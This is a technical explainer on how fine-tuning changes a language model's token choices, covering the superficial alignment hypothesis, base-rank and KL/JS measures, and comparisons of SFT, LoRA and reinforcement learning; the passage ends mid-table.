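# Which response tokens change when a language model is fine-tuned, and what this says about how alignment is learned

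## Supervised fine-tuning and the tokens it trains on

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage of training that turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers requests. Developers start with a model trained on a very large body of text, collect a much smaller set of prompts with good responses, and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. Although the tuned model behaves very differently, researchers who compared models before and after SFT word by word found that the original model would have written the same thing at all but a small share of places in a response. Researchers still disagree about what this implies for how a model becomes an assistant.

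### From base model to assistant

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. This set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these single steps:

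$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

To produce a response, a program feeds the prompt to the model and picks one token from the distribution, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by probability. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again. The context for a position is everything before it, both the prompt and the response so far. Each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next, so a response that opens with "Sorry" usually continues very differently from one that opens with "Sure".

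A base model is a language model after this first, large round of training (pretraining) and before any fine-tuning. It continues the text it is given. Lambert gives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. The continuation names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some remarks on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on the same base, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both answers begin with the same name but differ in what follows, mainly because the tuned model stops.

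### What the loss counts

SFT keeps the objective of pretraining, which is to predict the next token, and changes the data. For an example with prompt $x$ and response tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the quantity that training lowers (the loss) is

$$L=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(y_j\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

A response token to which the model gives probability 1 adds nothing to this sum, one at probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61. Implementations commonly divide the total by the number of response tokens.

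The prompt enters the sum only as context for the response. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, derives this from the product rule. The log-probability of the prompt and response together equals the log-probability of the prompt plus that of the response given the prompt, and SFT sets the first term to zero. Practitioners call this masking, and they do it because they want the model to write answers, not predict users' questions.

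In this example, the prompt is "Capital of Australia?" and the response is "The capital is Canberra." Each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, and a special marker ends the response. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Part of the example | Probability before training | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital / of / Australia / ? | prompt | masked | 0 |
| The | response | 0.20 | 1.61 |
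| capital | response | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| is | response | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Canberra | response | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| . | response | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| closing marker | response | 0.02 | 3.91 |

Six tokens count toward the loss, which totals 7.19. More than half of the loss in this made-up case comes from the closing marker, because a base model tends to keep writing after the answer is complete. Almost none comes from the fact the user asked for. Real markers also separate the user's words from the assistant's. Lambert describes a small exercise with a one-billion-parameter model. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the markers, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers and ends them properly. Each step in SFT is small compared with pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model family, he lists a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining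 and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

Masking a token removes it from the training loss but leaves it in the model's input. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) goes further with response tuning, which deletes the instruction from each training example so that the model trains on responses alone. For conversations with several turns, some developers compute the loss on only the assistant's last reply, while others include all its replies. Both groups mask the user's turns.

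Masking the prompt is standard practice. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta stopped collecting fine-tuning examples at 27,540 and zeroed the loss on prompt tokens to train Llama 2-Chat, the tuned model in some of the best-known token comparisons. This may not be the best choice. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tuned five base models on three datasets with 35 pairs of weights for prompt and response tokens. The usual pair, zero for the prompt and full weight for the response, never had the best average over their five benchmarks. The best pair had a mean relative gain of about 6.55 percent over it. This probably overstates the benefit of changing the weights, since it compares one fixed setting with whichever of the 35 scored highest on the same benchmarks.

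### Teacher forcing

The loss above uses the probability of each response token given the *example's* earlier tokens, regardless of what the model would have written. This is called teacher forcing, which *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) traces to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. If the model gives "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra", the loss still uses the low probability of "Canberra", and the term for the full stop is computed as if the model had written "Canberra".

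In use, the model has to continue from its own tokens instead of being given the right ones. If it errs at one token in a hundred, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens exceeds 86 percent. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, that a model trained only on correct histories never practises recovering from a mistake.

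Bachmann and Nagarajan think there is a deeper worry than this familiar one, about what the model learns in the first place. They built a task in which several paths lead out from a starting point and the model must write down the path that reaches a given goal. Only the first step requires looking ahead. Once the training example reveals that step, the model can find every later one by looking up the single edge that leaves the previous point. Learning this lookup leaves little useful signal for learning the first step. The Transformer and Mamba architectures both failed the task on new graphs of the same kind. They designed the task to expose this fault, so it is weak evidence about ordinary chat responses. But it illustrates that in any SFT example, given the preceding tokens, some positions leave a great deal to learn and others almost nothing.

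### Training after SFT

Most current assistants are trained further after SFT, with methods that judge whole responses instead of supplying each token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then trains the language model to write responses that score well without drifting too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that skips the separate reward model and directly raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for rewarding the model's own answers when an automatic checker finds them correct, which is possible in fields such as mathematics.

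These differences matter for any before-and-after comparison. Llama 2-Chat was trained with both SFT and RLHF, so SFT alone does not explain how it differs from the Llama 2 base model.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Interest in single tokens grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, a claim about data that Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (May 2023). "Alignment" here means only the training that fits a pretrained model to users' requests and preferences. They wrote that "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A model pretrained on the web can produce forum quarrels, recipes, exam papers and advertisements. On this view, alignment selects the helpful answer from what the model can already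 produce and adds little to it. Zhou and colleagues inferred that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

They tested the corollary by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, using SFT and no reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 in a uniform helpful tone. Crowd workers then compared the responses of the resulting model, LIMA, with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43 percent of cases against GPT-4, 58 percent against Google's Bard and 65 percent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same LLaMA model tuned on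 52,000 examples.

These percentages include ties, and GPT-4 won in the other 57 percent. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to sixteen times more data of the same kind did not improve its responses, as graded by ChatGPT. Adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's 1,000 training examples raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2 to 76.1 percent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product and that an unlucky draw of tokens can produce a weak response. Lambert argues that a few thousand examples can raise a model's scores on chat evaluations, but that these gains do not always carry over to harder abilities.

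Even if all of the results are correct, they support the hypothesis only indirectly. They show that a little data is enough to produce good chat responses, which could be true for other reasons. Training went over the 1,000 examples several times and could adjust the whole network, so the size of the dataset doesn't obviously limit how much the model changed. Ratings of complete answers don't settle the question either, because they mix content with presentation. A worker who prefers one response to another can't tell whether its facts were available to the base model.

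In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) called LIMA's support for the hypothesis "indirect" for a similar reason. They had a tuned model write a response, then checked at every position whether the base model, given the same context, would have chosen the same next token. If the hypothesis is right, the models should differ on greetings, connectives and disclaimers but agree on the words that carry the facts. If tuning had supplied the knowledge, they should also differ on factual words. In one example, the answer is "Chihuahua", and the base model ranks that word first when it follows the tuned model's polite opening. Across the test set, the base model's first choice matched the tuned model's token at more than three quarters of positions.

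The test shows which tokens change more directly than it shows what the base model can do. The tuned model wrote the opening, and a base model on its own might never have reached the point where "Chihuahua" was the obvious next word. Later work has not settled the question. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) finds that reasoning keeps improving with more examples after style has levelled off, while *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) treats the fact that very short programs can adapt base models to demanding tasks as evidence for the hypothesis.

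### Changed outputs and influential data

Fine-tuning changes a response token when the base model would have chosen a different token at that position. It is easy to confuse the changed tokens with the training tokens that caused the change. For example, a tuned model might write "cannot" where its base model would have complied with a harmful request. The cause might be the same word in a few training refusals, the explanations that followed it, or examples that contain no refusal at all. Every training token acts on weights that the model uses everywhere, so training on a token can change the model's output in contexts where that token never occurs.

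Fine-tuning can change a model's responses even when no response token counts towards the loss. Chatterjee and colleagues tuned some models with the loss on the prompts alone. In many cases, though not all, the tuned model followed instructions better than its base model did.

Shen and colleagues survey methods that drop or reweight training tokens. Standard SFT gives every response token equal weight, and they argue that common, easy tokens then take up most of the training signal and crowd out the rare ones that matter for reasoning. Even if one of these methods could discard half of the training tokens without harm, half of the output tokens would not necessarily stay the same. A researcher can find the changed output tokens with just the models from before and after fine-tuning and a set of responses, even when the developer keeps the training data secret. Finding the influential training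 tokens requires access to that data, and usually further training runs with some of it removed or reweighted.

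## How a change at a single token is measured

Later studies of SFT and reinforcement learning reuse the token comparison that Lin and colleagues introduced, but they often measure the gap between the two models' predictions differently. The same position can count as changed under one measure and unchanged under another.

### Base rank

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts*, the web page that accompanies their paper, set out four steps:

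1. Choose a base model and a tuned model built on it, such as Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat.
2. Give the tuned model a prompt, let it answer by greedy decoding, and save its next-token distribution at every position.
3. For each position, give the base model the same prompt and the tuned model's response up to that point, and save the base model's distribution for the next token.
4. Compare the two distributions position by position.

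The base model assigns next-token probabilities at each position in the tuned model's response instead of generating its own. This works like teacher forcing, with the response in place of a training example. Because the whole response is known in advance, a single pass gives the distributions for every position.

Each distribution covers the entire vocabulary, which makes a direct comparison unwieldy. Lin and colleagues therefore reduce it to one number, the base rank, which is the place of the tuned model's chosen token when the base model's candidates stand in order of probability. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Outside the Policy*, write it as

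$$\text{rank}(y_t)=1+\left|\{v:\ \ell_{\text{base}}(v\mid x_{<t})>\ell_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x_{<t})\}\right|$$

Here $y_t$ is the chosen token, $x_{<t}$ is the context, and $\ell_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's raw score for a token, before scores are converted to probabilities. The formula counts the tokens that score higher than the chosen one and adds one. Converting scores to probabilities keeps their order, so ranking by either gives the same result.

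A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is above 3. Suppose the tuned model answers "Capital of Australia?" with "The capital is Canberra." and the base model gives these tokens the invented probabilities from the table in the previous section. The tokens "capital", "is", "Canberra" and the full stop are unshifted because each has a probability of at least 0.5, so no other token can outrank it. "The", at 0.20, might rank second to a line break, which would make it marginal. The closing marker, at 0.02, probably ranks below third, which would make it shifted.

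The cut-off at 3 is a convention, and Huang and colleagues offer it only as an example of a small threshold. *ADEPT* (2025), a study of continued pretraining, and *The Imitation Game* (2026), which compares SFT with reinforcement learning, use the same three classes with the same limits. Their figures are therefore easy to compare with those of Lin and colleagues, although the models and prompts differ.

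Lin and colleagues describe a token at a marginal position as one the base model is still likely to produce, and a token at a shifted position as one it is rather unlikely to produce. But a token's rank in the base model doesn't guarantee either description. If the top-ranked token has a probability of 0.99, the second-ranked token has at most 0.01, and the base model would almost never produce it. If four tokens share most of the probability about equally, the fourth-ranked token may have a probability of nearly 0.2.

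### Base probability, KL and JS

The simplest remedy is to report the base probability, which is the probability the base model gives to the chosen token. Lin and colleagues report it alongside base rank. It distinguishes a second-ranked token at 0.40 from one at 0.004, but it doesn't measure the tuned model's probability for that token or how the probabilities of the other tokens change.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full distributions. If $p$ is the tuned model's distribution in some context and $q$ is the base model's, then

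$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

For each token $v$, the logarithm measures how much more probable it is under the tuned model, and the sum weights these logarithms by the tuned model's probability for each token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a value of one nat means the token is about 2.7 times as probable under the tuned model. KL is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

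Consider a position where both models rank the same token first, but tuning raises its probability from 0.40 to 0.99. Base rank is 1, so the position is unshifted. With all other tokens lumped together, KL is

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.40}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.60}\approx 0.897-0.041\approx 0.86\text{ nats}$$

Lumping tokens together can only lower the result, so the true value is at least this large. Both models would produce the same token under greedy decoding, but with random sampling the base model would produce a different token 60 percent of the time and the tuned model would do so 1 percent of the time.

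Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, and tuning swaps the two values and changes nothing else. The tuned model's choice has base rank 2, so the position is marginal. KL is $0.41\ln(0.41/0.40)+0.40\ln(0.40/0.41)$, or about 0.0002 nats. A user who samples from the models could not notice this difference. Under greedy decoding, though, the swap changes the token, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

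The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence measures the distance of each distribution from their average, $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)$$

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses JS to study RLVR on mathematics problems. It chooses JS over KL partly because JS is symmetric, whereas KL depends on which model comes first. In the example where one token's probability goes from 0.40 to 0.99, KL is 2.09 nats from base to tuned and 0.86 nats from tuned to base. JS also cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average.

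Their remaining reason for using JS is that it stays finite when distributions are truncated. Many programs sample with a rule called top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets the others to zero and rescales the ones it kept. If one model keeps a token that the other has set to zero, KL in one direction is infinite. JS stays finite because the average $m$ is above zero wherever either distribution is. Distributions are often truncated even without top-p, because limited memory prevents researchers from retrieving probabilities for the entire vocabulary.

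The table below adds two more invented positions. In the first, the base model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.22, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19, and tuning swaps the highest and lowest of these. In the second, the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99, and the tuned model gives a different token 0.90.

| Invented position | Chosen token's probability, base → tuned | Base rank | Class | KL, tuned to base (nats) | JS (nats) |
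|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice, more certain | 0.40 → 0.99 | 1 | unshifted | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Two tokens nearly tied | 0.40 → 0.41 | 2 | marginal | 0.0002 | 0.00006 |
| Four tokens nearly tied | 0.19 → 0.22 | 4 | shifted | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Confident choice overturned | 0.004 → 0.90 | 2 | marginal | 4.7 | 0.52 |

Both divergences are very small at the only shifted position and largest at a marginal one. Real text may contain few such cases, but the percentage of unshifted positions does not show how many there are. The percentage is informative about greedy output, but KL or JS better describes the change in a model used with random sampling, which is common.

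None of these measures shows how important a token is. Writing "large" instead of "big" may move more probability than inserting "not", even though only "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence. To judge importance, researchers need other evidence, such as token-swap tests, which put one model's tokens into the other's text.

### From single tokens to whole responses

KL has one property that JS lacks, which is that its values at single tokens add up to the KL of the whole response. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the tuned and base models' distributions over entire responses, and let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be their next-token distributions at position $t$. The chain rule for KL is

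$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_t(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q_t(\cdot\mid x_{<t}))\big]$$

Meng and colleagues prove this in a few lines. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of $P/Q$ is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum over responses from the tuned model gives the left-hand side. For a fixed context, averaging a single term over the possible next tokens gives the KL at that position.

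The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over contexts that the tuned model produces by ordinary random sampling. A researcher can therefore estimate the total by sampling responses from the tuned model and adding up the KL at each position. If the contexts come from the base model, greedy decoding or truncated sampling, the sum still describes those texts, but it no longer estimates the divergence between the two models' responses in general.

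An estimate that takes less computation uses only the token that the tuned model sampled and takes the logarithm of its probability ratio. For the token that goes from 0.40 to 0.99, this gives 0.91 in 99 draws out of 100 and, if all other tokens are treated as one, −4.09 in the remaining draw. The average is 0.86, which is correct, but single values are noisy and can be negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proves that computing the exact KL in each sampled context is also right on average and never has higher variance. This adds little computation because the model already has to compute scores for the whole vocabulary to generate text.

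The chain rule makes it possible to check whether a change is concentrated in a few tokens. If 25 tokens in a 500-token response, or 5 percent, differ by 1.5 nats each, they contribute 37.5 nats. If the other 475 differ by 0.005 nats each, they add about 2.4 nats, which is 6 percent of the total, and the change can fairly be called sparse. If they differ by 0.05 nats each, they add 23.75 nats, which is 39 percent of the total. Those 23.75 nats amount to a factor of about 20 billion in the probability of the response, even though a difference of 0.05 nats at one token looks negligible on a chart that runs from 0 to 5.

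Meng and colleagues describe most positions as having near-zero JS divergence, but their text does not give the numerical threshold that "near zero" needs. In their comparison of vocabulary, they treat JS divergence below 0.01 as low and above 0.1 as high. They also publish percentile curves and histograms on a logarithmic scale, so readers can apply their own threshold.

JS values do not add up in this way. Twenty-five positions at 0.25 nats would sum to 6.25 nats, but the JS divergence between two distributions over whole responses cannot exceed 0.69 nats, the same limit as at a single position. Meng and colleagues derive an exact decomposition, but it replaces the equal weights in the average $m$ with weights that depend on how probable the text so far is under each model. Once a response has become far more probable under one model than under the other, later differences contribute little.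 JS is therefore convenient for sorting positions into changed and unchanged, but KL is better for measuring what share of the total change those positions account for.

### Choices that alter the result

Two teams can apply the same measure to the same pair of models and get different figures if one uses text written by the base model and the other uses text written by the tuned model. Most of the studies here use the tuned model's responses. Meng and colleagues treat each response as a reference path and ask how much the base model would have to change to follow it. Using the base model's text would instead show where the tuned model would have diverged from it. If the base model starts to repeat the user's question, for example, the tuned model's predictions probably differ sharply at that point. A comparison along the tuned model's response would miss this difference because the repetition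 isn't there.

Responses from the SFT training set come from neither model. The tuned model may have partly memorised them after several passes, which would make the gap between the models look larger than it is on new prompts. The three classes also lose their usual meaning, because the response token in the data may not be the tuned model's first choice. A fixed text is still useful for following a model through training. Meng and colleagues scored the final model's responses with earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If each checkpoint had written its own responses, changes in the text would have mixed with changes in the predictions.

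The chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, creates a problem with no clean solution. These markers may have appeared rarely or never in a base model's pretraining data, so if they are included in its input, some of the measured gap may be due to unfamiliar input. If researchers give the base model plain text instead, the two models no longer have the same context. Lin and colleagues don't specify a format in their definition of the context. When they had base models answer on their own, they chose a template in Markdown, a simple text format, because it worked best. Huang and colleagues use chat markers for one family of models and the plain labels "User" and "Assistant" for another. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message, can also affect the result, because a base model given an instruction to be polite may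 well predict a polite opening without any tuning.

Lin and colleagues use greedy decoding, so the token studied is always the tuned model's first choice. Meng and colleagues sample 32 responses to each problem, which covers more of what the model might write. But sampling makes base rank harder to interpret. If the base and tuned models were identical and gave three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sampling would pick the second or third token 40 percent of the time, and each of these positions would count as marginal even though fine-tuning had changed nothing.

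Comparing the chosen token's ranks in both models avoids this. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) uses the difference between the two ranks, alongside KL. *ADEPT* and *The Imitation Game* divide the base model's rank by the tuned model's rank, but only for shifted tokens. For identical models the difference is always 0 and the ratio is always 1. Under greedy decoding the tuned model's rank is always 1, so both measures depend only on the base rank. A few tokens can dominate the average of any rank measure. For example, a mean base rank of 5 over 100 positions could come from every token ranking fifth, or from 99 ranking first and one ranking 401st.

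Truncation can hide a change or exaggerate it. Meng and colleagues sample with top-p at 0.7 and by default compute JS on the truncated distributions, so that the measure matches what the models would write at that setting. Suppose tuning raises a token's probability from 0.72 to 0.98. Top-p keeps only that token for both models, so JS is exactly zero, although KL on the full distributions is about 0.25 nats. Now suppose the token goes from 0.69 to 0.71 and the base model's second choice has probability 0.20. Top-p then keeps two tokens for the base model and one for the tuned model, and JS is about 0.085 nats, compared with about 0.0002 on the full distributions. Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with other top-p settings and with estimates of the full distributions, and report that most positions still had near-zero divergence. Truncation alone is therefore unlikely to have produced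 their main result, though it could still affect the classification of many individual positions.

There is no standard threshold for the divergences. In their token-swap tests, Meng and colleagues intervene wherever JS divergence exceeds a threshold that ranges from 0.002 to 0.1, depending on the model, the test problems and the direction of the swap. A position at 0.05 would therefore count as divergent in one experiment but not in another. Varying the threshold is reasonable for testing how many swaps are enough, but it means the resulting percentages cannot simply be compared.

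The measured change also depends on how tokens are averaged. If 5 of the 10 tokens in a refusal shifted and 10 of the 490 tokens in an essay shifted, pooling all tokens gives 3 percent shifted, while averaging the two responses' percentages gives 26 percent. Pooling gives most weight to long answers, so a model that changed mainly in its short refusals could look almost unchanged. Differences in length also complicate plots of change against position, since the fiftieth token may end one response and belong to the introduction of another. Huang and colleagues therefore divide every response into 100 equal parts before averaging. Studies should also state whether the closing marker counts as a position, because it may be the only place where the models differ in an answer on which they agree word for word.

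### What the shared context hides

As with the "Chihuahua" answer, the comparison shows how the base model would continue the tuned model's opening, but not how often it would write that opening on its own.

Suppose a tuned model opens a 200-token response with "Thank", which the base model gives a probability of 0.001, and the two models agree on every later token. Then 99.5 percent of the tokens are unshifted, yet the base model would begin this way only once in a thousand tries. KL at the first token is close to 7 nats if the tuned model is nearly certain of "Thank", but it does not show what the base model would have written in the other 999 cases.

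Under greedy decoding, the base model produces the same tokens as the tuned model until the first position that is not unshifted. Its own response then diverges, so at later positions its predictions are measured on the tuned model's text rather than its own. If nine positions in ten are unshifted and the exceptions fall at random, the first exception comes at the tenth token on average, and the chance that the two greedy responses share their first 50 tokens is about 0.5 percent. The two models can therefore agree at most positions and still write responses that have almost nothing in common.

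Lin and colleagues also had the models answer on their own, and the base models did clearly worse. They report that base models tend to repeat the question, invent further questions, add surrounding information or answer in a way people dislike. GPT-4 graded helpfulness from 1 to 5 and gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model 3.05, against 4.10 for Llama 2-Chat of the same size. On 200 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, ChatGPT graded the base model's safety at 1.57 and the chat model's at 5.00. Yet the two models' predictions mostly coincide along Llama 2-Chat's responses.

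The comparison still needs a shared context, because without one the two texts would soon differ in topic and structure, leaving no matching positions to compare. A shared context also suits a test of what the base model already knows. Lin and colleagues note that a base model given the prefix "Thank you for asking! The" goes on to answer fluently. But agreement at most positions does not by itself show that two models behave alike. Showing that requires the base model to write at least part of the text.

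### Access to both models

Computing base rank under greedy decoding requires the tuned model's text and the base model's full ranking of tokens. KL and JS require the token probabilities from both models in every context, or close approximations. Researchers normally get these probabilities by running the models themselves, which is why the studies above use open-weight families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

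Even with open weights, the earlier model is not always a base model in the strict sense. Huang and colleagues use "base model" for the model they start reinforcement learning from. In their main experiments this is Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B, both of which Alibaba had already tuned as assistants before release. A token comparison against such a model measures only what the last round of training added, so a small change is not evidence that turning a pretrained model into an assistant changes little.

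Outsiders cannot run the comparison on closed frontier models because developers typically keep the base model private and offer the tuned model through an interface that returns text, sometimes with probabilities for a few top tokens. A researcher could score the closed model's responses with an unrelated open base model, but the result would mix the effect of tuning with differences in size, vocabulary and pretraining data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether closed models follow the pattern found in open ones unless a developer publishes the comparison or gives researchers access to both sets of weights.

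## How many tokens change after fine-tuning

Later studies start from the count by Lin and colleagues. Across 1,000 prompts from nine existing datasets, an average of 77.7 percent of the tokens generated by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat were unshifted, 14.5 percent were marginal and 7.8 percent were shifted. The unshifted and marginal tokens, 92.2 percent of the total, had a base rank of 3 or better.

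In a 300-token answer, about 67 tokens would not be the base model's first choice, and about 23 of those would be shifted. If these tokens were spread evenly, a 20-token sentence would contain four or five of them, including one or two shifted tokens.

Llama 2-Chat had both SFT and RLHF, but Vicuna-7B v1.5, built on Llama 2, and Mistral-Instruct, built on Mistral 7B, had only SFT. Lin and colleagues put the shifted share at 5 to 7 percent across all three pairs of base and chat models. The 7.8 percent left over in the Llama 2-Chat averages is slightly above that range. The difference is small (23 shifted tokens in 300 instead of 15 to 21), but it is a reason to treat the percentages as approximate. The SFT-only pairs fall in the same range as the pair with RLHF, so SFT alone can leave most of a chat model's token choices unchanged.

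High agreement is also partly to be expected, because much of any text is predictable. After "the United Kingdom of Great", almost every language model ranks "Britain" first. Speculative decoding speeds up text generation only because a small model can guess many of the tokens that a larger one would write. Some of the 77.7 percent therefore reflects the predictability of English, and two models from different developers would probably agree on some of the same tokens. The share of unshifted tokens is easier to interpret when compared with the share after another kind of training.

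*The Imitation Game*, from September 2026, found that 78.9 percent of positions were unshifted after SFT, 15.6 percent were marginal and 5.5 percent were shifted. These figures are very close to those for Llama 2-Chat, but the match is partly a coincidence. The later study started from models that were already assistants (two sizes of Qwen3 and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1), and the SFT taught them to solve reasoning problems step by step.

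### LoRA and full fine-tuning

SFT can train all of a model's weights or only a small set of added ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only pairs of much smaller matrices, adding each pair's product to a selected weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4 percent as many.

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared the two methods on Llama 2 base models of several sizes. Their training sets ranged from LIMA's 1,000 examples to a mixture of 326,000. They scored the tuned models' greedy responses to 800 of the 1,000 prompts that Lin and colleagues had used, leaving out the 200 on safety, and averaged KL, base probability and base rank over all tokens. (Their paper uses "SFT" for full fine-tuning only, although LoRA training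 was supervised too.)

LoRA changed the token distributions very little, even with more data. Full fine-tuning changed them much more, and more evenly across each sentence. Larger models changed less under either method. Ghosh and colleagues also found that the RLHF-trained models in the earlier work behaved more like their LoRA models than like their fully fine-tuned ones, so an extra stage of training does not necessarily move a model further from its base model.

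The smaller change did not make the answers worse. A LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples beat fully fine-tuned models trained on 52,000 and 326,000 examples on factuality and usefulness. On medical questions, a LoRA model trained on general data beat a model fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning degrades the base model's knowledge, and that LoRA avoids this because its answers still come mostly from what the model learned in pretraining.

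Their training settings may partly explain the size of the gap. They trained all models for three passes over the data with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the peak rate that Lambert lists for SFT of OLMo 2. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so a shared rate is likely to be high for full fine-tuning and low for LoRA. *The Imitation Game* used full fine-tuning at a tenth of the shared rate, with two passes over the data, and only 5.5 percent of tokens shifted. Full fine-tuning can therefore change the tokens at most positions, but it may change far fewer when the learning rate is low and there are fewer passes.

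### SFT changes more tokens than reinforcement learning with checked answers

*The Imitation Game* also reports results for models trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of RLVR. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. After GRPO, 95.1 percent of positions were unshifted, 4.8 percent marginal and 0.2 percent shifted (the figures add up to more than 100 because of rounding). Per 1,000 tokens, SFT changed the first choice at 211 positions and shifted 55, while GRPO changed the first choice at about 49 and shifted 2.

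Each run processed roughly 190,000 responses (the reported steps multiplied by the batch size). GRPO's learning rate was a fifth of SFT's, and its loss included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, both of which also favour a small change. Despite the small change, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average on general reasoning tests from 60.2 to 63.8, while SFT raised it to 61.7. For the DeepSeek model, SFT scored slightly higher on the same tests (51.2 against 50.2), and GRPO scored slightly higher on mathematics (64.2 against 63.0).

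*Sparse but Critical* reaches a similar conclusion using JS divergence. It mainly studies Qwen2.5-32B, a base model in the strict sense, after two kinds of RLVR. SimpleRL applies GRPO with tight limits on each update, while DAPO is a looser variant with no penalty for moving away from the base model. The paper measures divergence on the tuned models' own answers to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Divergence was near zero at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO. Similar patterns appeared on AIME 2025, on a set of graduate-level science questions and with other models.

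The gap between 83 and 98 percent reflects the variety of training setups called "RLVR." Meng and colleagues isolated the effect of one setting by training a 7-billion-parameter model twice with DAPO, changing only the cap on how far an update could raise the probability of a sampled token. With the cap at 20 percent instead of 28, fewer positions changed, but the largest changes were larger.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B with SFT, making five passes over 42,000 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. By the same JS measure, the SFT model had substantially more high-divergence positions than the DAPO model, and its divergence was higher throughout the response. They show this comparison only in charts, so there is no percentage to compare with the 83%. At positions with JS above 0.1, SFT also promoted more tokens from outside the base model's top three, the cutoff Lin and colleagues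 use for "shifted" tokens. DAPO mostly chose among tokens the base model already ranked highly.

Meng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not always produce sparse changes. Their experiment supports this, since SFT changed the same base model less sparsely than DAPO did. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the two models differed in both training method and training text. The SFT model imitated long responses by DeepSeek-R1, whereas the DAPO model learned from its own attempts.

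In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues trained SFT and RL versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct final answers. They trained one SFT model on solutions with a long stretch of thinking and another on solutions without it. They trained the RL model on the problems alone, rewarding correct answers.

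As an illustration they list every token whose rank had changed in one response to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | SFT: tokens with a changed rank | RL: tokens with a changed rank |
|---|---|---|
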